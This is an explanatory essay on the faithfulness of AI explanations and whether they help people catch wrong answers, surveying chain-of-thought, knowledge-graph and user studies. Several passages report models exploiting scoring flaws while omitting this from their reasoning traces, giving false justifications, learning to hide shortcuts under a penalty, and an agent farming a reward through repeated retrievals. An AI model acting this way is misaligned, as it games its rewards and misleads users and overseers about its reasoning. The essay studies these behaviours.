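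People who think a checkable justification is enough can point to mathematics. A mathematician may believe a theorem on a hunch and find the proof a month later. The proof did not produce the belief, but it still shows anyone who follows the steps that the theorem is true. Similarly, if the two triples that lead from the Sydney Opera House to Copenhagen are both true, the answer is true as well.

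Most reasons don't establish an answer so completely. The recruiter's chatbot gave an applicant's short work history as the reason for her low rank, but the actual cause was her postcode. A short work history doesn't prove that she belongs near the bottom of the list, so the recruiter has to rely partly on the chatbot's judgment. In cases like this one, people who call an unfaithful explanation worthless have the better argument, because a false account of that judgment is worse than none.

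How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how often stated reasons are unfaithful, which researchers can measure.

### Changing the reason to see whether the answer changes

If a model gave an answer because of a certain fact, a different fact should lead to a different answer. A researcher could give a model the two opera house triples and record its answer and its stated reason. The researcher would then replace (Jørn Utzon, place of birth, Copenhagen) with a false triple that ends in Aalborg, and ask again. Researchers call such a change an intervention. For an answer a, an original reason r and an altered reason r′, its effect is

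$$\text{effect} = P(a \mid r) - P(a \mid r')$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers "Copenhagen" 98% of the time when given the true triple. If substituting the false triple lowers this to 5%, the effect is 0.93, and the answer almost certainly came from the triple. If it lowers this only to 90%, the effect is 0.08. The triple then had little influence on the answer, so an explanation that cites it is unfaithful.

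Jeripity Venkata's false sentences were an intervention of this kind. Whether models followed them depended heavily on the prompt. The same citation could therefore be faithful or unfaithful depending on the hidden instructions.

Deleting a fact is a weaker test than replacing it. A model that took Utzon's birthplace from a triple may still recall it after the triple is deleted, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use it. A changed answer shows that the stated reason had some effect, but not that it was the only one. If an applicant's work history and postcode both affected her rank, an explanation that named only her work history would still pass the test.

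### Hints that models don't mention

Testing a model's own explanation is harder because the model wrote the reason itself. One approach is to edit the reasoning trace and have the model answer from the altered text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers at Anthropic did this by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes into them. They reported that the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight tests, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. A trace for an easy question may therefore have little effect on the answer.

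Another approach is to add something to the prompt that could change the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice version of the opera house question 100 times and picks "Aalborg" 4 times. A researcher then adds the line "A professor of architecture thinks the answer is Aalborg", and the model picks "Aalborg" 60 times. The hint caused about 56 of those answers. If only 15 of the 60 traces mention the professor, at least 41 of those 56 answers have traces that don't mention the hint.

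Anthropic's researchers ran this experiment in 2025 and published it as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting, and a note claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so users can't treat length as a sign of candour.

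The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces. In some traces, they instead gave a false justification for the wrong answer, which would have looked like an ordinary argument to a reader without the answer key.

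METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment later in 2025. Anthropic's hints had been simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. METR made some of them so complicated that the model had to work through them in writing, and the traces then almost always showed that it had used them. METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that traces are more useful for catching complicated reasoning than the earlier figures suggest.

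The two results are compatible. A trace is good evidence about steps that the model couldn't have done without writing them out, and poor evidence about everything else. This is only partly reassuring for end users, because the influences they most need to know about are often simple enough to work without being written out. A user who writes "I thought he was born in Aalborg" has unintentionally given the chatbot a hint. The chatbot may then agree and justify "Aalborg" with facts about Utzon's childhood, without mentioning that the user's remark swayed its answer. Current models are also well ahead of those in both studies and can do more steps without writing them out, so METR's finding probably holds for fewer questions now.

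### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalising bad reasoning when it appears in a trace can lead a model to leave it out of the trace. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

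Anyone judging the model by its traces would have overestimated the improvement. The penalty applied only when the model described a shortcut, so the model could avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. OpenAI's researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2025, when they deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks and it learned to cheat without writing about it. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

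This finding is awkward for companies that want to show reasoning to the public. Users prefer traces that are short, tidy and free of embarrassing admissions, and a company could easily train a model to write them. That would raise ratings but make the traces less faithful. A company can avoid this particular problem by keeping the raw trace out of training and giving users a separate summary, although the summary can also leave things out.

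### Right answers from the wrong graph

A knowledge graph is easier for researchers to change than a model's own prose. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested what happens when the facts in the prompt belong to a different question.

The study used 125 questions about entries in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each question came with about 50 triples. Some formed the answer path, and the rest were true facts about related things. For the wrong graph, Canedo replaced these with the triples from another question, so a question about the opera house might come with 50 facts about a South Korean university.

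The models worked under two sets of instructions. A strict prompt told them to answer using only the provided facts and to quote the triples they used. A permissive prompt told them to combine the facts with their own knowledge. Canedo scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards overlap with the correct answer:

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
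| Correct graph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Wrong graph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No graph | 0.035 | Not tested |

With a third prompt, which simply asked models to answer to the best of their knowledge, the score without a graph was 0.299.

In a further experiment with four of the models and the strict prompt, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced all the other triples with unrelated ones. The score barely changed, from 0.579 to 0.583. It also barely changed on the 48 questions that models could not answer at all without a graph. So the large drop under the wrong graph came from losing the answer path rather than the facts around it. The study never removed part of a path, so it doesn't show how models answer when, for example, the graph includes the architect but not his birthplace.

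The 0.231 under the permissive prompt matters most for explanations. Canedo divided the questions by whether the models could already answer them without a graph. With the wrong graph, the score was 0.551 on the questions they could already answer and 0.006 on those they couldn't. Almost every right answer given with the wrong graph therefore came from memory. If a product had displayed the supplied triples as its reasons, users would have seen correct answers next to unrelated facts.

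Irrelevant triples would at least look odd, but a correct answer with the correct graph is harder to judge, because the path looks like a perfect explanation whether or not the model used it. Dividing 0.231 by 0.627 does not show that 37% of those answers came from memory, since a model that relies on memory when the graph is useless may still use the graph when it is helpful.

Under the strict prompt, the score dropped almost to zero. Canedo attributes this to models declining to answer, so the drop may not show that their answers come from the graph. A model might recall "Copenhagen" from memory and give that answer only if it finds support among the triples. Changing Utzon's birthplace to Aalborg in the graph would show whether the answer comes from the graph or from memory, but Canedo's wrong triples came from unrelated questions and were not chosen to contradict the right answer.

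The quoted evidence doesn't show whether the stated reason produced the answer either. With the correct graph, about 91% of the triples that models quoted were in the prompt. Canedo calls this measure evidence faithfulness, but a model that recalled its answer and then found a matching triple would also get a perfect score. When models had to quote evidence before answering, slightly more of the quoted triples were in the prompt and the answers were slightly less accurate.

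Canedo acknowledges two weaknesses in the study. The wrong graph both removes the right facts and adds irrelevant ones, so either change could cause its effect. The tests with a wrong graph and with no graph also used different prompts. On average, scores were 0.068 lower with the wrong graph, but GPT-5 scored higher with a wrong graph (0.387) than with none (0.334), which the change of prompt might explain. An earlier version of the study concluded that graphs hurt performance on complex questions, but Canedo retracted that finding after noticing that it rested on the same kind of mismatch.

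The two columns of the table are also hard to compare. The strict prompt demanded a fixed format that the scoring software could read easily, while the permissive prompt produced free text. Depending on how the software handled free text, the strict prompt appeared either to lower the score with the correct graph by 0.045 points or to raise it by 0.039, and both results were statistically significant. The choice of questions is another limit, since the simple ones all came from one benchmark and the complex ones from another. Of the 117 questions whose answers could appear in a graph, only 92 had all their answers there. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the "correct" graph contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt.

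None of this undermines the contrast between 0.551 and 0.006, which comes from a single prompt and a single kind of graph. The contrast suggests that a displayed path is least reliable as an account of how the model reached its answer when the question is about something famous. The model has little to recall about a company's private graph, so a correct answer there is much more likely to have come from the facts shown. But all of Canedo's questions were about public facts, so nobody has yet confirmed this with the same set-up.

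### Reached answers and supported answers

Canedo gave each model its facts. Many newer systems are agents, which query a graph several times and decide what to look up next. Their records show which facts they had retrieved before they answered. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms for this.

- An answer is correct if it matches the known answer.
- It is reached if it appears somewhere in the results of the agent's queries.
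- It is supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it, so that running the full query on those triples alone would return it.

Suppose an agent recalls from training that Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House and queries the graph only for his place of birth. The graph returns "Copenhagen", so the answer is correct and reached, but it isn't supported because the agent never retrieved the triple that names the architect. A user who followed the record from the start would find nothing connecting the building to Utzon.

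Sun and colleagues report a case in which an agent called Plan-on-Graph was asked which airline has the Embraer 195 in its fleet and is based at an airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The agent retrieved only one relevant fact, that Kenya Airways operates the Embraer 195. It answered "Kenya Airways" and explained that the airline is based at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport, which is named after her father. All of that is true, but the agent had looked up only the part about the aircraft. The agent that Sun and colleagues trained made nine queries and retrieved every fact needed for the answer.

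Their explanation for such gaps is that ordinary training rewards only the answer. Their own method, FoG, also rewards evidence. A language model writes practice questions from known triples, so the software knows in advance which triples support each answer. During training, it measures the agent's coverage:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{|T \cap S|}{|S|}$$

S is the set of supporting triples and T is the set that the agent retrieved. The total reward for an attempt is

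$$R = 0.7\,F_1 + 0.3\,\text{Reached} + 0.5\,\text{Valid} + 1.0\,\text{Cov}$$

where Reached is 1 or 0 and Valid is the share of the agent's actions that ran without an error. For the opera house question, S contains two triples. The agent that queries only Utzon's birthplace has a coverage of 1/2 and earns 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. An agent that first queries the architect and then his birthplace earns 2.5. Without the last term, both would earn 1.5, and training would have no reason to prefer the complete record.

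The software credits each triple only to the query that first retrieves it. When Sun and colleagues rewarded every retrieval instead, the agent learned to retrieve the same triples repeatedly, and 29.4% of its queries were repeats, compared with 8.6% under the original rule.

They tested the reward on a model with 4 billion parameters. The two versions below differ only in whether training included the coverage term:

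| Test | Coverage reward | Correct | Reached | Supporting triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | No | 74.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |
| WikiWebQuestions | Yes | 76.9% | 86.4% | 78.3% |
| GTSQA | No | 47.0% | 61.0% | 51.4% |
| GTSQA | Yes | 50.5% | 65.3% | 58.6% |

Coverage rose by 5 to 7 points and accuracy by about 3, so users do not have to give up correct answers to get better evidence. But even the improved agent missed more than 40% of the supporting triples on the harder test. Some of those misses may be harmless, because a question can have more than one valid path and the measure counts only one set of triples. When Sun and colleagues replaced the coverage reward with one from a language model that judged the agent's reasoning, coverage rose by less than 2 points. This suggests that rewarding an agent for reasoning that seems good does little to make it look things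 up.

A supported answer is strongly justified, but the justification may still be unfaithful. An agent with this training has learned to collect evidence, but it could do so and still take its answer from memory. To find out, a researcher could change a triple in the middle of the path so that the graph gave Eero Saarinen as the architect of the opera house. An agent that used what it retrieved would then look up Saarinen's birthplace, while one that relied on memory might still look up Utzon's. FoG's evaluation did not include such a test.

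### Scoring where an answer came from

Some systems keep a clearer record because software, rather than a model, produces some of their answers. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) presents one such system, CCoR, and a measure to go with it.

The paper's example is the question of which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. Following relations from the award to its winners and then to their directors produces a list of candidates, but some may not be American. Earlier agents often left the language model to remove those directors, and it might wrongly keep Tom Hooper, who is British. CCoR looks for a second chain of relations, here nationality, and uses the database to filter the list. If it can't find one, the model filters the list from its own knowledge. If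 the first chain fails as well, the model answers entirely from memory.

Each answer gets a grounding score of 1 if the database produced it, 0.5 if the database produced the candidates and the model chose among them, and 0 if it came from memory. The average is the system's Knowledge Grounded Rate. Multiplying this by F1 gives a combined score, Faithful-F1. With GPT-4.1-mini on Complex WebQuestions, the results were:

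| System | F1 | Grounding | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting without a graph | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

Think-on-Graph's F1 was only 6 points higher than that of a model with no graph. On an easier set of questions, the same model answering directly without a graph scored 47.7, again with a grounding score of zero. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a system used its graph. When Liu and colleagues removed the second chain and left the filtering to the model, the grounding score fell from 69.1 to 49.8, while F1 fell only from 57.8 to 52.0.

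The combined score is flawed because it multiplies two averages. A system that answers one question correctly from memory and another wrongly from the database has an F1 of 50% and a grounding rate of 50%. Its Faithful-F1 is therefore 25%, although neither answer was both correct and grounded. Multiplying the two scores for each answer before averaging would fix this. The half mark for partly grounded answers is also arbitrary. In the directors example, the error was in the part the model contributed.

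For a user, the three grades would be more useful than any average. A small label reading "from the database", "chosen by the model from a database list" or "from the model's memory" would be faithful, because the software can track which route it took. The label would require no extra calls to the model, but it would not cover how the model picked the relations.

### Removing triples to see which ones matter

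When a model reads a set of triples and writes its own answer, no log can show which triples it used. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE* (Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani et al., 2025) estimates this by deleting triples and seeing how the answer changes, much as LIME does with words.

1. The system answers the question with the full graph.
2. Software makes 20 altered copies of the graph, each with some triples missing.
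3. The system answers again from each copy, and the software measures how similar each new answer is to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the similarity from which triples were present.

In simplified form, the formula is

$$S = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

where S is the similarity, and z is 1 if triple j was present and 0 if it was missing. A large β means that the answer changes a lot without that triple. The system then colours the graph so that the most influential parts stand out. For the opera house question, the architect and birthplace triples should be the darkest. If the model is answering from memory, deleting them changes nothing and the whole graph stays pale, which would itself be useful to know.

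This approach is sound in principle because it is a real intervention, but it can miss a triple that has a substitute. If the graph records Utzon both as "architect" and as "designer", deleting either one may have no effect, and only the copies that lack both will show that the answer depended on having one of them. With just 20 copies, few may lack both.

The evidence that KG-SMILE works is thin. The researchers tried it on ten questions about diabetes and compared the items it highlighted with a list of the relevant ones. They scored the match with AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The average was 0.88 when the model always chose its most probable token and 0.74 when it sampled. But the list contains the items that ought to matter. If the model had relied on other items, a faithful explanation would have scored badly, so this is closer to a test of plausibility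 than of faithfulness.

The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between these AUC values and published accuracy figures for GPT-3.5-turbo. A high correlation would mean that the highlighting looks better where the model is more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the highlighting reflects what the model did. The paper also gives two values for each correlation. For random sampling, the value is 0.07 in the text and 0.85 in a table. The formula fit the results almost perfectly, with errors around a quadrillionth. Errors that small usually mean that a formula has enough adjustable numbers to match any 20 results, so the good fit is not evidence that the ranking is right.

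Another obstacle is that each analysis took 17 to 27 seconds and required 20 extra answers. A user might accept that for a medical question, but probably not for a question about an architect's birthplace.

### Rules that run and judgments that feed them

When a system follows a written procedure, its explanation can be guaranteed to match what produced the answer, as with a database query, but only for part of the decision. For example, when ordinary code applies the hypothetical clinic's referral rule to a patient's nine PHQ-9 scores, the explanation "your total was 7, and you reported no thoughts of self-harm" is faithful by construction.

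When a language model has produced the scores themselves from a patient's message, the same kind of test applies to the reasons stated for them. If the form gives 3 for sleep and quotes "I've barely slept for three weeks", a researcher can delete that sentence from the message and see whether the sleep score drops. If the score stays at 3, the model was relying on something else.

A model might also arrive at the outcome first and fill in the form to match. To detect this, a researcher could keep the sentence about sleep unchanged and add another, such as "My last doctor was sure I was depressed." That sentence might reasonably affect a clinician's overall view, but it doesn't indicate how often the patient sleeps badly. If the sleep score rises, the model is probably working backwards from a diagnosis. The code would then run correctly on numbers fitted to that diagnosis, and the explanation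 would look like an impartial calculation.

Designers can make this less likely by hiding the full rule from the model, as *Policy-as-logic* does, or by asking about each condition in a separate call, as CPGPrompt does. Neither step fully prevents it, because a model trained on many clinical guidelines can often predict what a high score will lead to.

The guarantee is less useful when the conditions require more interpretation. Most inputs to the urgent-care score are simple measurements that leave little room for dispute. For the customer with a broken kettle, the difficult question is whether the product is dangerous, and the model decides that before the rule runs. If the rule is only text in a prompt and the model also applies it, no part of the explanation is faithful by construction. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that models often made the decision a guideline called for while writing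 steps that departed from it, so the written steps can't have been a reliable guide to the decision.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what explanations are for, which no experiment can settle. A user who only wants to know whether Utzon was born in Copenhagen needs a good source, not an account of how the model produced its answer. The rest of the disagreement is factual. One side predicts that unfaithful explanations will lead users to make worse decisions, and the other predicts that they won't as long as users can check the reasons.

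In a fair test, the researchers would already know from interventions whether each explanation was faithful. They could write questions about invented people and buildings, so that no model could answer from memory, and supply the facts in a small graph. Some explanations would cite the triples that had changed the answer when the researchers altered them, while others would cite true and relevant triples that had made no difference. Both kinds would have to be equally long, clear and easy to check, since otherwise users might respond to the better-written ones.

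Participants would first decide whether to accept each answer. Some answers should be easy to look up, and others, such as the ranking of a job applicant, should be impossible to look up. Participants would then predict how the system would answer a slightly different question, such as one about another building by the same architect. If faithful explanations improved neither the decisions nor the predictions, there would be little reason to demand them for end users. If they helped only with the predictions and with answers that nobody can look up, a checkable justification would be enough for factual questions but not for judgments about people. The second result seems more likely, because users who can check a justification already have what they need to judge a single fact.

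Researchers could prepare most of this material without a company's cooperation, because swapping a triple or planting a hint only requires sending a model two versions of the same question.

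## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

An explanation of a wrong answer can expose the mistake or make the answer more convincing. For example, a chatbot might wrongly say that Jørn Utzon was born in Aalborg and add that he grew up there. One reader may notice that people don't always grow up where they were born. Another may decide that if the chatbot is right about Utzon's childhood, it is probably right about his birthplace too. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers show people right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and record which ones they accept.

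### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Suppose an experiment compares two explanations and gets these invented results:

| What people see | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| With explanation A | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| With explanation B | 75% | 35% | 70% |

Explanation B helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, while Explanation A only makes them accept more of both. On a questionnaire, people would probably report more trust with A, because they accept 75% of all answers when they see it, compared with 55% for B. Researchers therefore count right and wrong answers separately, and measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that people accept.

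The last column assumes that half the answers are correct. If the share of correct answers is r, and people accept a share A_c of the correct answers and A_w of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{right decisions} = r\,A_c + (1 - r)(1 - A_w)$$

If r were 90%, people shown explanation A would score highest, at 80%, compared with 74% for B and 68% for the answer alone. Anything that makes people agree more often with an accurate system raises their score, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the system is wrong.

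The choice of programs distorted much of the early research. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that experiments in which explanations seemed to help had mostly used programs far more accurate than the people, who would have done even better by leaving the decision to the program. In the paper's own experiments, people and programs together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations brought no improvement over simply showing the program's confidence.

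Another weakness of trust ratings is that they may not predict behaviour. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) notes that people who report more trust in a system don't necessarily rely on it more. PaperTrail lowered people's trust without noticeably changing how much of the AI's text they kept.

### Explanations and sources in one experiment

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the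 web.

The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The explanations therefore justified the answers and did not describe how a model had reached them.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
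| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column follows from the other two, because half of Theta's answers were wrong. Someone guessing at random would score 50%. Without sources, people did worse because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, and the wrong answers sounded right.

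Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources also made them accept more correct answers, but fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the reduction from sources.

People also had trouble judging the explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, but this fell to 28% when it added an explanation. People would therefore often miss evidence that a chatbot shows only on request.

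Some explanations contradicted the answer. In the Brazil example, Theta's answer was yes, but the populations in its explanation, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, make Brazil's share just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. All the contradictions came from three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions.

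The benefit of sources depended only partly on reading them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, 24.2% if they didn't, and 19.5% if there were no links to open. Even people who opened links gave the wrong answer most of the time. They also chose to open them, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

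Twenty-nine participants said they had rejected answers because the answers had no links. This habit is risky because a chatbot can also attach links to a false claim. The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and they tended to give accurate information even when the answer was wrong. The audits of AI search engines suggest that users can't count on links this good.

### Arguments for and against an answer

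Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning traces are public, had answered half of the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

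The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a justification that another model wrote afterwards, or that other model's arguments for and against the answer.

A text of this last kind about Utzon might read, "For Aalborg: he grew up there. Against: the question is about where he was born, and biographies give Copenhagen." Although this is still only a justification, it gives the reader an objection to test, which an ordinary justification leaves out. It also supplies an alternative answer, which is roughly the contrast that Miller says people want from an explanation.

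Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their own figures can test this. One of their tables gives the share of correct answers that people accepted, which the paper calls recall, and the share of all judgments that were right, which it calls accuracy. As half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted must be

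$$A_w = 1 + A_c - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

For the reasoning trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%. The full results are:

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
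| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Another table in the paper directly reports how often people accepted wrong answers. Its figures differ from those above by about a percentage point, and in it people accepted 54% of wrong answers both with the trace and with the answer alone.

These numbers don't support the claim about traces. Reading a trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by at most 2, so it helped people tell the two apart. People who read a trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw arguments for and against. The claim fits one-sided justifications somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but they also raised acceptance of correct answers by 14.

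The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest in the group that saw arguments for and against, at 40.9%. The group that saw the trace had a rate of 41.9%. So the paper's statement that traces and justifications increased false trust above the baseline contradicts its table.

The experiment was also small, with about 100 judgments behind each figure for wrong answers. A rough calculation suggests that two groups would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points, which is well below that threshold, as is the harm from one-sided justifications.

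If the differences are real, which format is better depends on how often the chatbot is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Arguments for and against led people to reject 8 more of every 100 wrong answers than the trace did, but also 8 more of every 100 correct ones. If these rates held for a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, people would reject nine additional correct answers for each additional error they caught. Arguments for and against would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might be true for a drug dose but probably not for a question about gardening.

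People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided justification was rated helpful most often (83%), although a different model wrote it afterwards. The trace was rated helpful least often (56.5%), although it was the only text DeepSeek R1 wrote before giving its answer. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but their judgments were right more often when they called it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). Confusion in a trace may therefore be a useful warning that a summary would remove.

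### Planted errors in school mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. They used school mathematics problems, such as finding the area in square feet of a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. A correct solution converts 6 inches to 0.5 feet, finds that the floor is 5 feet by 10 feet, and multiplies to get 50 square feet. A faulty one might convert 6 inches to 0.6 feet and get 72.

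The 125 undergraduates in the analysis each saw solutions in one of four formats. The baseline was ordinary text. An interactive version split the text into steps and coloured the important quantities. A program-like version had one line of simplified code per step. The graph version showed each quantity as a point and each operation as lines between points, so "10 tiles" and "0.5 feet" would both lead to "5 feet". Each participant judged ten solutions and had to identify the wrong step in any they thought contained an error.

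| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues call the first column an error detection rate, but nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so someone who marked all of them wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. A format that only made people more suspicious would have done well. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced test would have taken too long. The second column is more convincing because general suspicion doesn't help anyone find the faulty step. In that column, the graph scored 19 points higher than plain text.

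The three interactive versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that graphs are the best format. All three also shared aids that the plain text lacked. They kept the problem in view beside the solution, listed the main quantities, used the same colour for a quantity wherever it appeared, and had buttons for moving through the steps. Any of these could account for much of the improvement. The paper also reports the same test statistic for judgments, faulty steps and time. This is probably a copying mistake, but the follow-up comparisons for the first two measures have their own figures.

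The graph showed steps in a calculation, and participants could check every step with basic arithmetic. Knowledge graphs show facts about the world, so this result isn't evidence for them. If a knowledge graph wrongly gave Aalborg as Utzon's birthplace, a clear drawing of the triple wouldn't help a user who didn't already know it was wrong.

The result for program-like steps is more relevant to systems that write their reasoning as code. Students found most of the planted errors in a few lines of these steps, but they had all taken mathematics beyond high-school level, so the result may not carry over to patients.

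### A near miss with visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students with a background in science or engineering on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the puzzles, students chose the missing picture in a pattern. The researchers paid them for each correct answer.

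In a study with 27 people, each person answered a puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

A larger study gave ten puzzles each to 100 people in five groups of 20. One group worked alone and solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other groups saw an AI's answers, which were wrong on four puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of important areas or a list of probabilities. The groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5% of the puzzles, with no significant difference between them.

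In the figures that attracted attention, people who read a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5%. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper, from April 2026, was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and said in its abstract that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". A revision on 18 August changed the title and removed the word "persuasion". It kept both figures but reported that the differences in recovery between the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

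If the kind of help made no difference to recovery, chance would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The result is too weak to support a general law about persuasion, but it isn't evidence that explanations are harmless either. With only 20 people per group and four wrong answers each, the study would have had trouble detecting a small or moderate effect.

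Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. First, the written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second, recovery required a person to reject the AI's wrong answer and also choose the correct picture from the other seven. Someone who noticed the error but chose another wrong picture didn't count, so a recovery rate of 16.2% doesn't mean that people accepted the other 83.8% of wrong answers. The list of probabilities may also have helped people find the correct picture by showing the AI's second choice.

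### The opposite result with logic questions

In the LSAT study, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, and again the AI was wrong on four of them. This time, written explanations did best:

| What came with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Errors recovered from | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
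| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People with ChatGPT's explanations accepted more correct answers and recovered from more wrong ones. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%. Good explanations should produce this pattern, but people still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so at least one set is probably a mistake, which makes the evidence on recovery less certain.

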